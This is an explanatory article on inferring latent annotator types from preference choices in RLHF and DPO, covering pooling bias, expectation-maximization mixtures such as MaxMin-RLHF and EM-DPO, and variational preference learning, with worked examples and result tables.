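# Discovering Latent Annotator Groups Without Demographic Labels in Preference Learning

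## What is a latent annotator group, and why look for one without demographic labels?

Developers train chatbots partly on the choices of people called annotators. An annotator reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and training turns many thousands of these picks into a standard for how the chatbot should answer. But annotators disagree about what makes a response better, including how long it should be and whether it should have caveats. A latent annotator group, or latent type, is a set of annotators who judge responses by the same standard. Nobody has recorded who belongs to the group, so an algorithm has to infer this from the annotators' choices.

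### From choices to a reward

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training with annotators who disagree, describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then generate pairs of responses, ask annotators which response in each pair they prefer, and use these preferences to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

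Fitting the scores requires a rule that connects them to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so an annotator should pick A in roughly 73 of 100 such comparisons. A difference of 3 gives 0.95 and a difference of 0 gives 0.5. Adding ten points to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

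The formula has no term for which annotator made the choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to this kind of training, points out that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on annotators' choices, without an explicit reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so disagreement among annotators affects it in much the same way.

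### What pooling does

A pooled model is a single reward model fitted to all annotators' choices. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators prefer a plain answer to a technical one with probability 0.9, and the other 20 prefer the technical answer with probability 0.9. Annotators then choose the plain answer in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, which the pooled model fits with a reward difference of about 1.05 in favour of the plain answer. The actual difference is about 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority, so the pooled model doesn't match the preferences of any of the 100 annotators.

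Chakraborty and colleagues derive the general result that the pooled loss is lowest when the model's choice probabilities equal the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. The last step of training, which maximises reward, then shifts the policy towards plain answers for everybody instead of keeping technical answers at 26%. Halpern and colleagues note that when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, even a small gap in reward can move a lot of probability.

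With three or more possible responses, a pooled model generally cannot reproduce the average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not a Bradley–Terry model, which limits the derivation in *MaxMin-RLHF* to cases where the model is flexible enough to match the mixture. Otherwise, training gives the pooled model the closest fit it can achieve. If data is unlimited and each response can be given any score, that fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

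Borda counts favor compromise options. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of reader judge summaries. The first type gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second swaps the rewards for long and short summaries, and the third gives medium summaries 1 and the rest 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, at 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the other lengths, but a randomly chosen reader picks a medium summary over either alternative 50.3% of the time, and the pooled model ranks it first.

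Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, produced the same effect in simulation. One imaginary annotator likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. The dataset did not record who made each choice, and the resulting model served lukewarm coffee, which neither likes. The researchers also mixed choices from two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long sentences, and the language model learned to write medium-length sentences.

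When one group is much larger, the compromise is close to the majority's preference. In a small experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. After training on the pooled choices, the language model GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short, even though the majority cared little about length.

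Their larger experiment varied the ratio between two groups of annotators, both played by GPT-4. One group had instructions to choose responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other to choose responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on both groups' choices and measured its accuracy, meaning how often it correctly predicted the choices in the test data. The last column of the table shows accuracy recalculated with each group weighted by its size in the training data.

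| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average, groups equal | Average, groups weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Minority accuracy fell from 0.704 to 0.42 at 10:1, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Most of the drop had already occurred at 2:1. A developer who tested the 10:1 model on choices from the same population as the training data would not notice the problem, because accuracy on that test would be 0.689 (last column), slightly higher than in the balanced case.

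A language model simulated these annotators by following opposite instructions, so the figures show how pooling can affect a sharply divided population. They don't show how divided real annotators are.

### Types, and the data needed to find them

The alternative is to let the reward function vary. Shirali and colleagues assign every individual to a type u, and each type has its own reward function r(·; u). Within a type, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The population's choice probability is the average over types:

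P(A preferred to B) = Σ share(u) × P(A preferred to B, given type u)

Grouping annotators into types is a compromise between fitting a separate reward function for each person and fitting one for everyone. Most people never supply enough choices to fit their own function, and a single function erases the disagreement between people. Two people belong to the same type if they choose alike, whether or not they share a background or anything else.

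Annotators may also disagree because some of them are careless. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume one hidden true preference for each comparison and estimate how reliably each annotator reports it. They describe this preference as a statistical summary and don't insist that it is the one correct answer. Still, their model gives a low reliability score to an annotator who consistently prefers what most others reject, and it can even count that person's vote for one response as evidence for the other. A model with latent types would treat the same votes as a sign of a second standard. A few scattered labels cannot show which interpretation is right. In *HateXplain*, a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split might reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post,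 as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges about its own analysis.

How far anyone can go in telling these apart depends on what the dataset stores beside each choice. There are three cases.

- **Choices with group labels.** Each record includes a category such as the annotator's age band, gender or country. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) works with such data: every training example contains the annotator's demographic group, and the method cannot run without it.
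- **Choices with annotator identifiers only.** A code such as "user1008" links all the choices that came from one person and reveals nothing else about them.
- **Anonymous choices.** The dataset lists comparisons and outcomes, with no way to tell whether two of them came from the same person.

The annotator identifier matters because it can distinguish populations that look identical in anonymous data. Suppose everybody in one population picks A over B with probability 0.8, while in another, 80% of people always pick A and 20% always pick B. A wins 80% of the time in both. But if the identifier links two choices by each person, on the same or a closely similar pair, 32% of people in the first population pick A once and B once, and nobody in the second does.

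Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about annotators, no method can in general learn how responses rank by average reward across types, even with unlimited data. Knowing which pairs of choices came from the same person is enough to estimate how much the types differ on a comparison, and so to correct DPO approximately. With further assumptions, anonymous data can sometimes be enough to separate annotators. Dumoulin and colleagues separated their two coffee drinkers without identifiers, but the same approach failed in their language-model experiment.

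Most methods for finding latent types require annotator identifiers but not demographic labels. Expectation-maximization, for example, groups annotators according to which of several reward models best predicts each person's choices, taken together.

### Reasons to work without labels

Demographic labels are often unavailable. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half of those it examined, report no annotator demographics. The others usually reported age, gender or language, and only three recorded political leanings. Preference data for chatbots have a similar gap. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) list missing identifiers and demographics among the shortcomings that led them to collect their own data, from 1,500 people born in 75 countries.

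Demographic labels are also sensitive. Data-protection rules in many jurisdictions give special status to ethnic origin, sexual orientation and health, according to *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025). *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) warns that even gender, age and place of residence together may be enough to re-identify someone. Leaving the labels out reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) reports that individual ratings could be predicted well without demographics. It also found that annotators' answers to seemingly innocuous survey questions could be used to predict their race and gender much better than chance. A long record of choices linked to one identifier might also reveal these traits.

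More fundamentally, the division that matters may not be demographic. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts who had judged the same pairs of responses, and found that the two pools disagreed substantially. Recording annotators' age or country would not capture that split. Preferences for length or formality might also cut across demographic groups. Even a detailed profile can miss the standard a person applies when rating responses. *Drift* (2025), a paper on personalised chatbots, cautions that the persona in a PRISM participant's profile may not match the one behind that participant's ratings.

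Categories fixed in advance also hide differences among the people in them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking each to choose among responses that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within each country, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. A separate reward model for each country would average over these differences. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) models a demographic group mathematically as a mixture of latent subcommunities, each with its own average judgement. A model of the group's average therefore still pools subcommunities that judge differently.

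### The case for collecting them anyway

Without demographic labels, nobody can check which groups a model serves badly. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of language models in content moderation, compared models' judgements with those of annotators from ten groups defined by age, gender and region. When it profiled the models on three other datasets, they agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The ordering was less stable when the profile came from the annotators' own dataset.

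A latent type cannot replace that knowledge. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their pooled choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms students who need the money. An algorithm that infers types might well find a cluster of users who want to hear about the grant. But the company could not learn from that cluster that these users are poor, or how many other low-income students were assigned to the majority's type or were never among the annotators.

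Researchers can collect demographic labels without training on them. PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile, with a "prefer not to say" option for each demographic question. Researchers can set the profiles aside while they infer annotator types from the ratings, then use them to check who falls into each type and whether the types match demographic or national groups.

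## How does expectation-maximization sort annotators into groups?

Researchers need to know annotators' latent types to fit a separate reward model to each type's choices, but they need the reward models to infer each annotator's type, by checking which model best predicts that person's choices. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a guess for either the types or the models, uses it to estimate the other, and alternates between the two until the estimates stop changing.

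The general algorithm dates from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) credits Gormley and Murphy with a 2008 variant that finds voting blocs from rankings. Their mixture used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. The top item is chosen with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, the next item is chosen in the same way from those left, and so on. The 2016 paper warned that the estimated blocs could be very different from the real ones if more than one set of blocs can produce the same rankings. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) later used such mixtures to learn several reward functions at once. The algorithms for language models have the same structure, with neural networks computing the rewards.

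### The likelihood of a mixture

Suppose there are n annotators and K types, and each type k has a reward function r_k. Let p_k(i, j) be the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to annotator i's jth choice under r_k.

If annotator i belongs to type k, the probability of everything this person chose is the product of p_k(i, j) over all the choices. Since nobody knows the type, the likelihood averages this product over the types, weighted by their shares of the population:

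L_i = Σ_k share(k) × Π_j p_k(i, j)

The log-likelihood of the whole dataset is the sum of log L_i over the annotators. Training adjusts the shares and reward functions to maximize it.

The product over choices is inside the sum over types, so a single type has to account for all of a person's choices. Computing this product requires the annotator identifier, which shows which choices belong to the same person. The product also treats a person's choices as independent, given their type, so two nearly identical comparisons count as two full pieces of evidence. This can make the algorithm too confident about that person's type.

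### Deriving the two steps

This likelihood is awkward to maximise directly. It contains the logarithm of a sum, so the best setting for each reward model depends on all the others. EM works with a simpler function that never exceeds the likelihood. For each annotator, take any positive weights q_i(k) that add up to 1 over the types. Because the logarithm is concave,

log L_i ≥ Σ_k q_i(k) × log [ share(k) × Π_j p_k(i, j) / q_i(k) ]

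The right-hand side is a sum of separate terms for each type. The E-step sets the weights so that the two sides are equal. The M-step then holds the weights fixed and changes the shares and reward models to raise the right-hand side. The likelihood, on the left-hand side, is always at least as large, so it cannot fall from one round to the next.

**E-step.** The two sides are equal when each weight is the posterior probability of the type, which Bayes' rule gives as

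q_i(k) = share(k) × Π_j p_k(i, j) / Σ_l [ share(l) × Π_j p_l(i, j) ]

For each type, the algorithm multiplies how common the type is by how well it predicts the person's choices. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

**M-step.** With the weights fixed, the shares and the reward models can be updated separately. The shares appear only in the expression Σ_k W_k × log share(k), where W_k is the sum of q_i(k) over all annotators. This is largest when the shares are proportional to the W_k, and since the W_k add up to n,

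new share(k) = (1/n) × Σ_i q_i(k)

A type's new share is thus the average posterior probability of belonging to it. For the reward models, the M-step maximises

Σ_i q_i(k) × Σ_j log p_k(i, j)

separately for each type. This is the usual objective for training a reward model, except that annotators carry different weights. Someone with a posterior of 0.88 for type 1 counts as 0.88 of a person when type 1's model trains and as 0.12 of a person when type 2's does.

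The posterior formula does not use the prompts an annotator saw as evidence of their type. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that prompts reach annotators at random, so every type is equally likely to see a given prompt and the prompt terms cancel out of the fraction. The assumption could fail if annotators write their own prompts. For example, a request for help with a physics proof may be evidence about the person's type, and the type's overall share would then be the wrong starting point for that person.

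### A worked example

Suppose there are two types of annotator, and one annotator has made four choices. The table shows the probability that each type's reward model assigns to each of those choices.

| Choice | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 1 ÷ type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| All four (product) | 0.3024 | 0.042 | 7.2 |

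If the two types are equally common, the posterior for type 1 is 0.3024 / (0.3024 + 0.042), or about 0.88. If type 1 makes up only 20% of the population, the same choices give a posterior of 0.0605 / (0.0605 + 0.0336), or about 0.64, where 0.0605 is 0.2 × 0.3024 and 0.0336 is 0.8 × 0.042. A rarer type needs stronger evidence to reach the same posterior. Four more choices with the same probabilities would square the likelihood ratio, raising it from 7.2 to about 52, and bring the posterior in the 20% case up to 0.93.

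The example above showed one E-step with the reward models already given. The next example shows full rounds with three annotators, who each compare a plain answer with a technical one four times. To keep the arithmetic simple, each type has one parameter, its probability of picking the plain answer. The starting guess is 0.6 for type 1 and 0.4 for type 2, with the two types assumed to be equally common.

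| Plain answers picked | Posterior for type 1, round 1 | Posterior for type 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 0 of 4 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The first annotator's 0.84 comes from 0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴). In the first M-step, type 1's probability becomes the weighted fraction of plain picks, (0.84 × 4 + 0.69 × 3 + 0.16 × 0) / (4 × 1.69), or 0.80, and type 2's falls to 0.30. The second round moves them to 0.88 and 0.10. Further rounds separate the two groups, bringing type 1's probability close to 7/8, the rate among the first two annotators, and type 2's close to 0, the third annotator's rate.

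### Soft and hard assignment

The procedure above uses soft assignment, in which every annotator belongs partly to every type. Hard assignment places each annotator entirely in the best-fitting type. This takes less compute, because each person's choices train one model instead of K. But it discards the uncertainty, so an annotator with a posterior of 0.51 for a type counts as much toward that type's model as one with 0.99.

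Hard assignment can create groups that don't exist. Suppose all annotators are alike and pick the plain answer half the time, and each makes three choices. By luck, half of them will pick the plain answer at least twice. If hard assignment puts them in one type and the rest in another, the types will appear to pick the plain answer 75% and 25% of the time. The next round leaves the split unchanged, because everyone is already in the type that fits them better. Soft assignment instead increases the mixture likelihood, which, with enough annotators, is highest when both types pick the plain answer half the time, the correct rate. If there were two equally common types that picked the plain answer 60% and 40% of the time, the same hard split would give estimates of 76% and 24%.

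MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues propose as an alternative to pooling, uses hard assignment. Each round assigns every annotator to the reward model that gives their choices the highest product of probabilities, then retrains each model on its annotators. The rule leaves out the types' shares, which amounts to assuming that all types are equally common. If type 1 had a share of only 10%, its posterior for the annotator in the four-choice example would be 0.44. Type 2 would then be the better guess, but MaxMin-RLHF would still choose type 1. Once the groups are fixed, the method trains a single policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst.

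To test the sorting, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 60 training users in two groups of 30 and fitted two reward models based on the language model Tulu2-7B. They ran the test with three pairs of opposed instructions: the school-student and PhD-student pair from their test of pooling, concise versus very informative answers, and friendly, funny answers versus unfriendly ones. After the fourth iteration, every user was in the correct cluster.

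The algorithm works when the groups want opposite things, are equally large, and there are as many models as groups. The experiment used only an even split, so it didn't test whether the algorithm can find a small group, the kind that pooling harms most.

### One policy for each type

MaxMin-RLHF needs a separate reinforcement learning stage to turn its reward models into a chatbot. EM-DPO, the algorithm that Chidambaram and colleagues published at the AISTATS conference in 2026, avoids this by building on DPO. It trains K copies of a language model, one for each type, and derives the rewards from them:

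r_k(response) = β × log [ probability under type k's policy / probability under the starting model ]

The constant β controls how far a policy may drift from the starting model. A response has a positive reward for type k if type k's policy is more likely than the starting model to produce it. The E-step puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and uses all of an annotator's choices, along with the current share of each type, to compute the posterior probability that the annotator belongs to each type. The M-step trains each type's policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's choices by the posterior for that type. Developers can serve the resulting K policies separately or combine them into one policy that limits the largest regret of any group.

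Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion-poll results by country. They simulated annotators from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%), and drew each annotator's answers from that country's poll results. For example, a simulated Mexican annotator supported using the army to fight drug traffickers with probability 0.84, opposed it with probability 0.13, and otherwise refused to answer or didn't know. Each answer became the preferred response, with a randomly drawn alternative as the rejected one. The 1,500 training annotators each answered 32 questions, which produced 48,000 comparisons. GPT-4 wrote ten rephrasings of every question, and the researchers held out some of the wordings for validation and testing.

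The researchers compared EM-DPO with three other training methods. One used the true country labels to train a policy for each country. Another grouped users by running K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the average embedding (a numerical summary) of the texts each user preferred. The third was pooled DPO. Each table cell gives the reward margin and then the accuracy. The margin is the average difference in reward between the preferred and the rejected response.

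| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True country labels | 0.733 / 0.703 | 1.302 / 0.740 | 1.233 / 0.738 | 1.183 / 0.779 |
| EM-DPO | 0.853 / 0.710 | 1.474 / 0.715 | 1.558 / 0.747 | 1.617 / 0.767 |
| K-means | 0.750 / 0.702 | 1.228 / 0.718 | 1.307 / 0.747 | 1.163 / 0.765 |
| Pooled DPO | 0.613 / 0.681 | 1.139 / 0.732 | 1.187 / 0.754 | 1.187 / 0.754 |

EM-DPO has the largest margin in every country, even compared with training on the true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found structure within the countries. That is possible, but additional training can also widen margins. A larger margin means only that a policy separates the two responses more strongly, which it can do without ranking more pairs correctly.

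Average accuracy across the four countries hardly differs between methods. It is 74.0% with true country labels, 73.5% for EM-DPO, 73.3% for K-means and 73.0% for pooled DPO. EM-DPO does better than the pooled model in Britain and Pakistan and worse in Indonesia and Mexico. The paper's settings list 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy was measured on that many, its standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, and chance could explain all of these differences. Using the true country labels improved average accuracy by only one percentage point over pooling, so any clustering method had little to gain.

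The scoring also favours methods with more policies, because the researchers used whichever policy had the highest average margin on each country's evaluation data. EM-DPO had four policies to choose from, K-means had two and pooled DPO had one. The scores measure how well the policies fit each country, which is only indirect evidence of whether EM-DPO grouped users from the same country together.

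### Assigning comparisons instead of people

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, change what belongs to a type. Their model treats each comparison separately and lets the weights depend on the prompt x:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = Σ_k w_k(x) × P(A preferred to B, given x and component k)

A small neural network, the router, reads the prompt and outputs the weights w_k(x). Training uses gradient descent for everything instead of alternating between two steps, but the calculation is closely related to EM because each component's gradient is multiplied by that component's posterior probability for the comparison. Every update therefore contains a soft E-step.

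MiCRo needs no annotator identifiers, so it can train on anonymous data, but it can't combine evidence from the same person's choices. If the four choices in the worked example were anonymous and the types equally common, their separate posteriors for type 1 would be 0.67, 0.58, 0.46 and 0.75. All are below the 0.88 that the choices give together, and the third would count mostly towards type 2.

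MiCRo's components are also not groups of people, as they are in MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO, but standards that annotators apply in particular comparisons. The same annotator could fall under one component when judging a poem and another when judging code. A component's average weight isn't a share of the population, because anonymous data can't distinguish a few annotators who always apply a standard from many who sometimes do. Developers therefore couldn't use these weights to find out how many people a chatbot serves badly.

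The experiments by Shen and colleagues fit this reading, because the hidden differences in their data were between criteria. They used HelpSteer2 and RPR, which rate responses on several attributes, such as verbosity or humour. They turned each attribute's ratings into comparisons, removed from the training data any pairs on which all attributes agreed, and mixed the rest without labelling which attribute each comparison came from. On RPR, one of the ten components predicted 100% of the comparisons for clarity but only 28% of those for linguistic creativity. Another predicted 95% for linguistic creativity and 28% for clarity. Choosing the best component for each attribute gave an average accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model. Prompt-dependent weights did about 5.5% better than fixed ones on RPR and about 1.1% better on HelpSteer2.

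Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *MoPLEx*, from a comparison that also assigned rankings one at a time. They ran MaxMin-RLHF, EM-DPO and MiCRo on two datasets with known clusters. UltraFeedback has four equal clusters, one for each criterion used to rank the responses. For Persona, the researchers used 12 of the dataset's demographic profiles as clusters. The three methods placed about 27% of rankings in the right cluster on UltraFeedback, where random guessing would give 25%, and 18% to 20% on Persona, where guessing would give about 8%. Li and colleagues' own method, which runs soft EM on longer rankings, reached 71% and 57%. It lengthens each ranking by adding responses generated by a language model and treating them as worse than the originals.

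Sorting annotators poorly can make predictions less accurate than not sorting them at all. On Persona, pooled DPO, which doesn't sort annotators, predicted 57.7% of pairs correctly, while the three earlier mixtures predicted between 49.6% and 53.2%. But this test put MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO at a disadvantage, because they are designed to combine many choices from each person. The test scored the assignment of single rankings, and on Persona a ranking was just one comparison between two responses.

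### Starting points, local optima and the number of types

Even with plenty of data for each annotator, the outcome of EM depends on where it starts. The simplest failure occurs when all K reward models begin as identical copies with equal shares. Every annotator then has a posterior of 1/K for every type, so all the models train on the same data with the same weights and remain identical, each equivalent to a single model trained on the pooled data. This is a saddle point, which EM would leave if the models differed slightly. EM-DPO starts with K copies of one fine-tuned model, so Chidambaram and colleagues use K-means to set the initial assignments and make the copies diverge. They warn that EM may still converge to a saddle point.

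EM can sort annotators into different groups depending on its starting model. For example, half the annotators might prefer long responses and half short ones, while half of each group prefers a formal tone and half a casual one. A mixture with two types can split them by length or by tone. If both preferences are equally strong, the two splits fit equally well, and EM will find whichever one its starting model is closer to. Both are local optima, meaning that no small change improves the fit. A researcher who ran EM only once would find one split and see no sign of the other.

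The usual remedy is to run EM from many random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. With language models this takes a lot of compute, because each run trains K models again. If several solutions fit equally well, this doesn't determine which is right, although it would at least show that there are several. Starting from K-means takes less compute, but the initial groups may partly follow topics, because the average embedding of the texts a person preferred reflects what the questions were about as well as the person's taste.

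Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the initial assignments could instead come from annotators' demographics or from a language model acting as a judge. Demographics might well give a better start. But if EM settles near its starting point, the final groups will resemble demographic ones partly because EM started from them, and researchers could not treat the resemblance as an independent finding.

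A mixture can also collapse onto one component. In hard assignment, a type that loses all its annotators has no data to train on and may never recover. Shen and colleagues keep all the components in use by adding a penalty that pulls the router's weights towards equality. This penalty could misrepresent a lopsided population, because it favours equal weights even where one standard accounts for 90% of the comparisons.

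Researchers must choose the number of types, K, because EM does not determine it. The best achievable fit to the training data never gets worse as K increases, since an extra type can always duplicate an existing one, so researchers compare values of K on held-out data. For EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues used a validation set with examples from every simulated group. Reward margins peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that, while accuracy showed no trend. They chose four types for both of their datasets. This matches the number of countries in GlobalOpinionQA, but the other dataset, a personality questionnaire answered by simulated users, had only three underlying personalities.

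Choosing K too large seems to hurt less than choosing it too small. In MiCRo, accuracy on RPR suffered with one or five components and stayed stable with more, as the extra components tended to receive little weight. But too many components made it harder to adapt the router to users' stated criteria later, so Shen and colleagues propose merging components whose predictions on held-out data are highly correlated. On Persona, which has 12 true clusters, Li and colleagues found no significant gain from using more than 12. Real data has no true number to check against. Chidambaram and colleagues expect that preferences vary continuously and use types as an approximation. If so, the best K would depend partly on the amount of data, since a larger dataset could support more types even with the same annotators.

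## How do variational models infer an annotator's preferences from a few choices?

Variational models allow for continuous variation by replacing the types with a latent vector for each annotator, a list of numbers that gives the person's position in a space of possible tastes. People who choose alike should get similar vectors, and someone whose taste lies between two groups can have a vector between theirs. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the method that later work builds on.

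### From choices to a latent vector

VPL trains two networks together. An encoder reads several choices by one annotator and outputs a probability distribution over that person's latent vector. A reward model then scores responses using both the text and the vector. With language models, the procedure is as follows:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
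2. For each of the annotator's choices, a small network combines the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses into one summary.
3. An attention layer merges the summaries into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over the latent vector.
4. VPL draws a vector z from this distribution and attaches it to the embedding of each response in a new comparison. The reward model returns r(response, z).
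5. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of the annotator's actual choice, and training adjusts both networks to raise it.

The encoder usually takes eight choices as input. The vector has 512 numbers with GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama2-7B. The variance represents uncertainty, so choices that reveal little about a person should produce a wide distribution. Each training comparison appears four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the annotator's other choices. Poddar and colleagues found this repetition essential on larger datasets.

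VPL needs no further training for a new annotator, because the encoder takes the person's choices and outputs the distribution in a single pass. Like EM, it needs annotator identifiers. The version for robots and other control tasks also needs the same number of choices from everyone. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a requirement of VPL in general, but the attention layer in the language version accepts varying numbers, and one of the original experiments used between two and eight.

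### The evidence lower bound

The likelihood of an annotator's choices has the same form as in a mixture, with an integral over vectors instead of a sum over types:

L_i = ∫ p(z) × Π_j p(i, j | z) dz

Here p(i, j | z) is the probability of annotator i's jth choice given the vector z, and p(z) is the prior, the distribution of vectors before anyone has made a choice. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, in which each number in the vector has mean 0 and variance 1.

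A mixture with four types needs four evaluations per choice. The integral over z has no formula, because z passes through a neural network, and it covers too many dimensions to compute numerically. Trying ten values for each of the 512 numbers in z would take 10^512 evaluations. Averaging over random draws from the prior would also work badly, since very few draws would explain a particular person's choices. An exact E-step is also infeasible, because Bayes' rule has the same integral in its denominator.

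VPL therefore uses the inequality behind EM, with the encoder's distribution q(z) in place of the weights on types:

log L_i ≥ E_q[ Σ_j log p(i, j | z) ] − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term is the average log-probability of the annotator's choices over vectors drawn from q, and it rewards vectors that predict the choices well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, each number in the vector contributes

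½ × (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

where μ is its mean and σ² its variance. This is zero only if the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The penalty discourages the encoder from giving every annotator an isolated, very precise vector that memorises their choices.

Suppose one number in the vector records whether a person likes long answers. The encoder gives it a mean of 1 for people who do and −1 for people who don't, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which subtracts 0.82 from the bound. If knowing this preference raises the probability of each of eight choices from 0.5 to 0.9, the first term rises by 8 × log(0.9/0.5), or 4.7, so the bound rises overall. If the text alone already predicts each choice with probability 0.80 and the vector only raises this to 0.82, the first term rises by 0.2, and the bound is higher when the encoder puts no information about the person in the vector.

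Unlike the E-step in EM, the encoder usually leaves a gap between the two sides of the inequality, because one network serves all annotators and can only output Gaussians. Developers also multiply the KL term by a weight β, and with a weight below 1 the result may no longer be a lower bound. Poddar and colleagues list a weight of 0.0001 for one language dataset and zero for the other. With a weight of zero, the objective no longer keeps the vectors close to the prior, so the results on that dataset do not test the full variational method.

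### Putting rewards on a common scale

Training one policy to serve many annotators requires rewards that are comparable between people, which binary choices do not provide. Choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, and even the size of that difference is hard to estimate. If someone always picks A, a difference of 5 gives that choice a probability of 0.993 and a difference of 50 gives a probability of almost 1, so the two are hardly distinguishable from the data. A person's inconsistency would determine the scale of their rewards, but it is hard to measure from a few choices.

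Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different vectors. A policy trained on such rewards could gain ten times as much from pleasing one annotator as another, even though there was no evidence in their choices that the first cared more.

Their solution replaces each reward with the average probability of winning a comparison:

scaled r(A, z) = average over B of P(A preferred to B, given z)

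The alternatives B come from a sample of the data. The scaled reward is a Borda count for one latent vector instead of the whole population, and it always lies between 0 and 1. If three responses have rewards of 0, 5 and 10 for one person and 0, 50 and 100 for another, their scaled rewards are roughly 0, 0.5 and 1 for both people. In a simulated maze, policies trained on these scaled rewards reached the annotator's goal more often than policies trained on rewards divided by their mean or maximum.

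### Experiments with simulated annotators

VPL's experiments used only simulated annotators. In the control tasks, they compared states according to a hidden goal, such as which location in a maze the agent should reach or where a household robot should put a bowl. VPL succeeded more often than a pooled reward model, including in a test with 100 annotators who ranked five locations for the bowl. Questions that everyone answers the same way don't help identify an annotator's preferences, so VPL can choose the questions whose answers would reveal most about the latent vector. This cut the number of questions it needed by about half.

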